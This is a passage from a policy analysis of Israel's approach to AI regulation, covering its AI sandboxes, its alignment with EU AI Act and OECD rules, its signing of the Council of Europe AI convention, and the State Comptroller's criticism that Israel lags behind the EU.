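The public record doesn't name the winning regulators, so nobody outside the government can check whether a particular one started on time. An OECD article about a November 2025 webinar, *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, describes an Israeli fund that gives regulators money, legal advice and mentoring, but it doesn't name any sandbox the fund had supported.

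The absence of final reports is weaker evidence, because winners had to submit them to the steering committee and the organizers did not promise to publish them. Winners also had a year from the actual announcement to submit their reports, and that announcement could easily have come late. The organizers had allowed two weeks to judge the proposals, but a later call for a health sandbox took about twelve weeks from the deadline to the announcement. At that pace, the winners of the July call would have been announced in January 2026, and their reports would not be due until January 2027.

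The call was also slightly unclear about what counted as a launch. One clause required winners to operate the sandbox within six months, but in the application form they had to promise only to invite companies to apply by then. A regulator that did the minimum could have published an invitation in month six and written its final report six months later, after choosing companies and running a very short trial.

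### The education and health sandboxes

Israel has started other AI sandboxes outside this call. On 22 July 2025 the education ministry and the Israel Innovation Authority (2025) announced one for personalized learning systems in public schools, with an initial NIS 10 million, ten times the maximum for all winners of the July call combined. *Israel launches first-of-its-kind AI sandbox for public education*, published by JNS, quotes the innovation minister, Gila Gamliel, calling it a "deep conceptual shift". The school sandbox can't have resulted from the July call, because applications were still open.

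It is less clear whether the health sandbox came from the July call. The health ministry and the Innovation Authority invited companies to apply between 7 January and 14 April 2026, within the period when winners of the call were supposed to do so. But the Israel Innovation Authority's *Regulatory Sandbox for Breakthrough AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2026) places the sandbox under the authority's own Pilot Fund. The health ministry could have received separate help from the center, but no evidence of that has turned up.

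On 9 July 2026 the two bodies announced the program's first three companies, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Launch of One of the First Regulatory Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their systems deal with pregnancy care, heart failure and home ultrasound. The program is for AI that does more than advise a doctor. *Israel Launches Regulatory Sandbox to Test Autonomous Medical AI Systems* (Russ, 2026) quotes the health ministry's director general as saying that regulation must let innovation reach patients safely.

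The pilots will take place in Israeli hospitals. Blizovsky (2026), in *האם אלגוריתם יכול להחליט בלי רופא?* ("Can an algorithm decide without a doctor?"), writes that the central test is whether a system can detect when it lacks enough information and should pass the decision to a doctor. High average accuracy could hide a failure to do this. For example, a system that estimates a baby's weight correctly in most pregnancies may still be dangerous if it reports the same confidence when the scan is poor.

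These sandboxes are better evidence of experimentation than the July call because the health ministry has chosen companies. They do not yet show that experiments lead to better rules. According to the OECD article, even South Korea, which has considerable experience with regulatory trials, finds it hard to turn their results into better regulation. The article suggests judging sandboxes by changes such as clearer rules, faster approval of compliant systems, and updated laws or standards. For the health ministry, a useful result would be a rule, supported by pilot data, on when an AI system must hand a case to a doctor.

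## Keeping Israeli rules compatible with those of other countries

If the health ministry writes a rule on when an AI system must hand a case to a doctor, foreign companies will have to meet it to sell in Israel. Israeli companies will have to meet both that rule and the rules of every country they export to. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology addressed this problem in its 2023 policy with an interoperability principle, under which regulators should keep their rules consistent with foreign rules "to the extent possible". The policy also recommends that the ministry take an active role in international organizations and work with other countries on AI policy.

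Israeli officials can help negotiate a treaty that the country's regulators never apply, and those regulators can adopt foreign rules that no Israeli helped write. So far there is much more evidence that Israel has taken part in international discussions than that its rules match those of other countries.

### Why the justice ministry fears uniquely Israeli rules

According to the State Comptroller's full report, the justice ministry warned auditors in July 2024 that AI rules unique to Israel, if they differed from the leading rules abroad, could keep foreign AI systems out of the country. Such rules could also hurt Israeli companies, the ministry said, because they often sell mainly to global markets.

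Both risks are plausible for a small country. A foreign developer may decide that Israel has too few customers to justify a separate version of its product, and the IAPP raised the same concern about exporters.

But this is only an argument against unusual rules, since Israel could pass a broad AI law that closely follows the European Union's. The ministry's case against legislation depends more on its other reason, that regulators need tools they can update as the technology changes. The recent history of the EU's AI Act gives that reason some support.

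### An exporter with two foreign markets

A hypothetical Israeli company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has customers in France and in a second country that has privacy and discrimination laws but no AI law.

The AI Act applies to the company's French sales even though its offices are in Israel. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the Act covers providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment as one of the Act's high-risk fields, along with biometrics, education, migration and access to essential services. The company will therefore need a risk management system, a quality management system, and a plan for monitoring the software after the sale.

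Until July 2026, the company would have expected to meet these requirements by 2 August 2026. Nine days before that deadline, the EU published an amendment, the AI Omnibus, that postponed it by 16 months. The European Parliament's research service had described the problem in March: countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and so were the technical standards and compliance tools for high-risk systems (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

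The main current dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), except the transparency date, which comes from Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; transparency rules for content generators already on the market before August |
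| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate |

So the company has another year before the most demanding rules apply to its French sales. In the second country, it only has to obey the general laws.

Now suppose that an Israeli regulator wants to protect job applicants too. It has roughly three options:

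- **Leave the matter to existing law.** The company has no new costs, but applicants in Israel get no protection designed for AI.
- **Copy the EU's rules.** The company can use the same documents in France and Israel. However, a competitor that sells only in Israel and the second country now has to pay for European-style compliance without making any European sales. Copying also requires maintenance. If Israel had adopted the original EU date and failed to change it in time, its companies would have had to comply 16 months before their European competitors.
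- **Write an Israeli rule.** The cost depends on the details. If the regulator accepts the risk assessment that the company wrote for the EU, the extra work is small. If it demands a different test for bias, with its own categories and paperwork, the company has to do everything twice and a French competitor may stay out of Israel.

Under the third option, rules can be compatible without being identical. For example, the two risk levels that Israel's financial regulators suggested can work alongside the AI Act's four if a bank can easily convert one classification into the other.

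Disagreement between leading countries also doesn't necessarily prevent a company from complying with all their rules. The second country doesn't prohibit anything the EU requires, so the company can build its product to the EU standard and sell it in both places. The rules conflict only when one country requires what another forbids, such as keeping applicants' data for later bias checks.

Deciding how strict Israel's rules should be is harder. The English summary of the policy doesn't name the leading countries or explain what a regulator should do when they disagree. One Israeli regulator could follow the EU and another the United States, and both would be following the policy. The coordination center could recommend a common choice but not impose one.

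### Shared principles, different definitions

The policy's ethical principles are the clearest case of alignment. The ministries adapted them from the OECD's because they wanted regulators and companies to use the same terms, and the OECD's terms are already familiar abroad. Goldschmidt also found that the Israeli principles align with the OECD's.

Sharing the OECD's principles helps only a little, because they are general enough to suit governments with very different laws. Two countries can agree that people deserve an understandable explanation but disagree about which decisions require one, how detailed it should be, and whether a company can refuse to give one to protect a trade secret. The Israeli version leaves room for all these disagreements, since it calls for explanations "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases".

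The definition of AI is less well aligned. According to the State Comptroller's full report, the ministries defined AI as a machine's ability to learn to perform a human action and improve at it and, more broadly, as all technological operations that extract information and insights from databases. The OECD updated its definition in November 2023, a month before the policy appeared. The updated definition describes a system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

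Taken literally, the broader half of the Israeli definition could include an ordinary sales report from a company database, which few people would call AI. This is harmless in a non-binding policy. But if a regulator copied the definition into a rule, an exporter's software might count as AI in Israel but not in its foreign markets. Using the OECD's definition would be an easy way to avoid this.

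### Israel's part in drafting the convention

The English summary of the policy mentions two international bodies in which Israel takes part, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Israel was one of 11 non-member states that helped the committee draft an AI treaty over two years, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

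Israel signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty* quotes the innovation minister, Gila Gamliel, as saying that signing made Israel "a full partner in the creation of international policy". Nine countries and the EU signed that day. The article mistakenly says that 57 nations signed, which is the number of countries that helped draft the treaty.

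Israel therefore took an active part, at least by attending the talks, but its influence on the text is harder to judge. The State Comptroller's full report notes that countries can carry out the obligations gradually and in different ways, and that this flexibility was essential for Israel and other countries. Because other countries wanted it too, its inclusion may not reflect Israel's influence.

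The policy also calls for Israel to take an active role in international standards, but it's unclear what Israel has done about this. Technical standards may matter more to an exporter than a treaty, because they specify how to test and document a product. For example, companies were waiting for the EU's delayed standards to learn how to comply with the Act.

### What the convention requires

Countries that join the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. According to the State Comptroller's full report, they must uphold principles that include personal autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, and reliability and safety. They must also identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have a remedy, including a way to complain to the authorities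 and, in suitable cases, to appeal to a human being.

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a country must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts". The European Commission (2025) explains that a country can do this either by applying the convention's obligations to private companies or by taking other appropriate measures.

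For example, the convention applies in full if a welfare office uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, even if a company runs the system for the office. If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, the government still has to address the risk, but it could rely on its existing banking and privacy laws.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI exempts national security, military uses and some research and development. The national security exemption applies to companies as well as government agencies, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). The article also criticizes the convention's scope as unclear, a problem it considers more serious because private companies play such a large role in AI. The exemptions leave out some of the most dangerous uses of AI, though Israel's 2023 policy wasn't written for military systems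 either.

The policy fits the convention poorly because the convention is strictest about the public sector, which the policy leaves out. Updating the policy to fit the convention, as the auditors recommended, would mostly affect rules for the private sector, where the convention gives countries the most freedom. To meet the stricter obligations, Israel would need to look at how its own ministries use AI.

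### Signed but not ratified

A government that signs a treaty shows support for it but agrees to be bound only when it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no Israeli ratification on 23 October 2026, more than two years after Israel signed.

By then, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). It therefore isn't in force for anyone yet, and ratification by Israel alone wouldn't change that.

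Some signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The database lists no declaration from Israel. Ukraine's choice would suit the Israeli approach best because the government could rely on the laws of each sector.

It is unclear whether Israel has changed any rule because of the convention. Signing it does not by itself give Israeli job applicants or borrowers any rights they can rely on. A rule change would be good evidence of alignment, especially if it gave people a new right, such as having a human review an automated refusal.

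### Is Israel behind Europe?

The State Comptroller of Israel concluded that Israel "lags behind the European Union" because the EU already had a law that regulates AI according to risk.

The innovation ministry replied that there are two main approaches: a broad law like the EU's, which Brazil was following, and regulation by sector, where the ministry grouped Israel with Japan and others. It accepted that a broad law gives clear and immediate rules, but said it is also rigid, expensive to comply with and likely to suppress innovation. The justice ministry likewise said that many countries preferred softer tools, though it wanted to keep checking whether the time for legislation had come.

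The Telem Forum objected to the idea that legislation is the right solution, or even the only one. It said the United States, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore had no dedicated AI law and weren't working on one.

These replies show that not every advanced country needs a broad law, but the auditors had not quite claimed otherwise, since they too accepted sectoral rules as an alternative. The lists of countries are also from 2024 and are now out of date. Japan, for instance, passed an AI law in 2025.

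There are also more than two approaches. Goldschmidt places Israel closer to the United States than to Germany or South Korea, but describes South Korea as using legislation to remove barriers and create certainty. A law can therefore be meant to help companies, and the innovation ministry does not mention this in its account of the costs.

The auditors' comparison with the EU is also weaker now. When they published it, the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in less than two years, and they are now a year away. The EU is still ahead because it has binding rules on banned uses and transparency, and a date by which companies must comply with the rest.

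The auditors have a stronger case when they complain that Israel had neither a broad AI law nor a government-approved policy for the sectors. Pointing to Britain or Singapore doesn't answer this complaint, because those countries could lack a general AI law and still have detailed rules for banks or hospitals. In the replies the auditors published, neither ministry gives an example of an AI rule that an Israeli regulator had issued under the policy. The ministries could argue that existing laws were sufficient in most sectors, but they would need the mapping of AI uses to show it.
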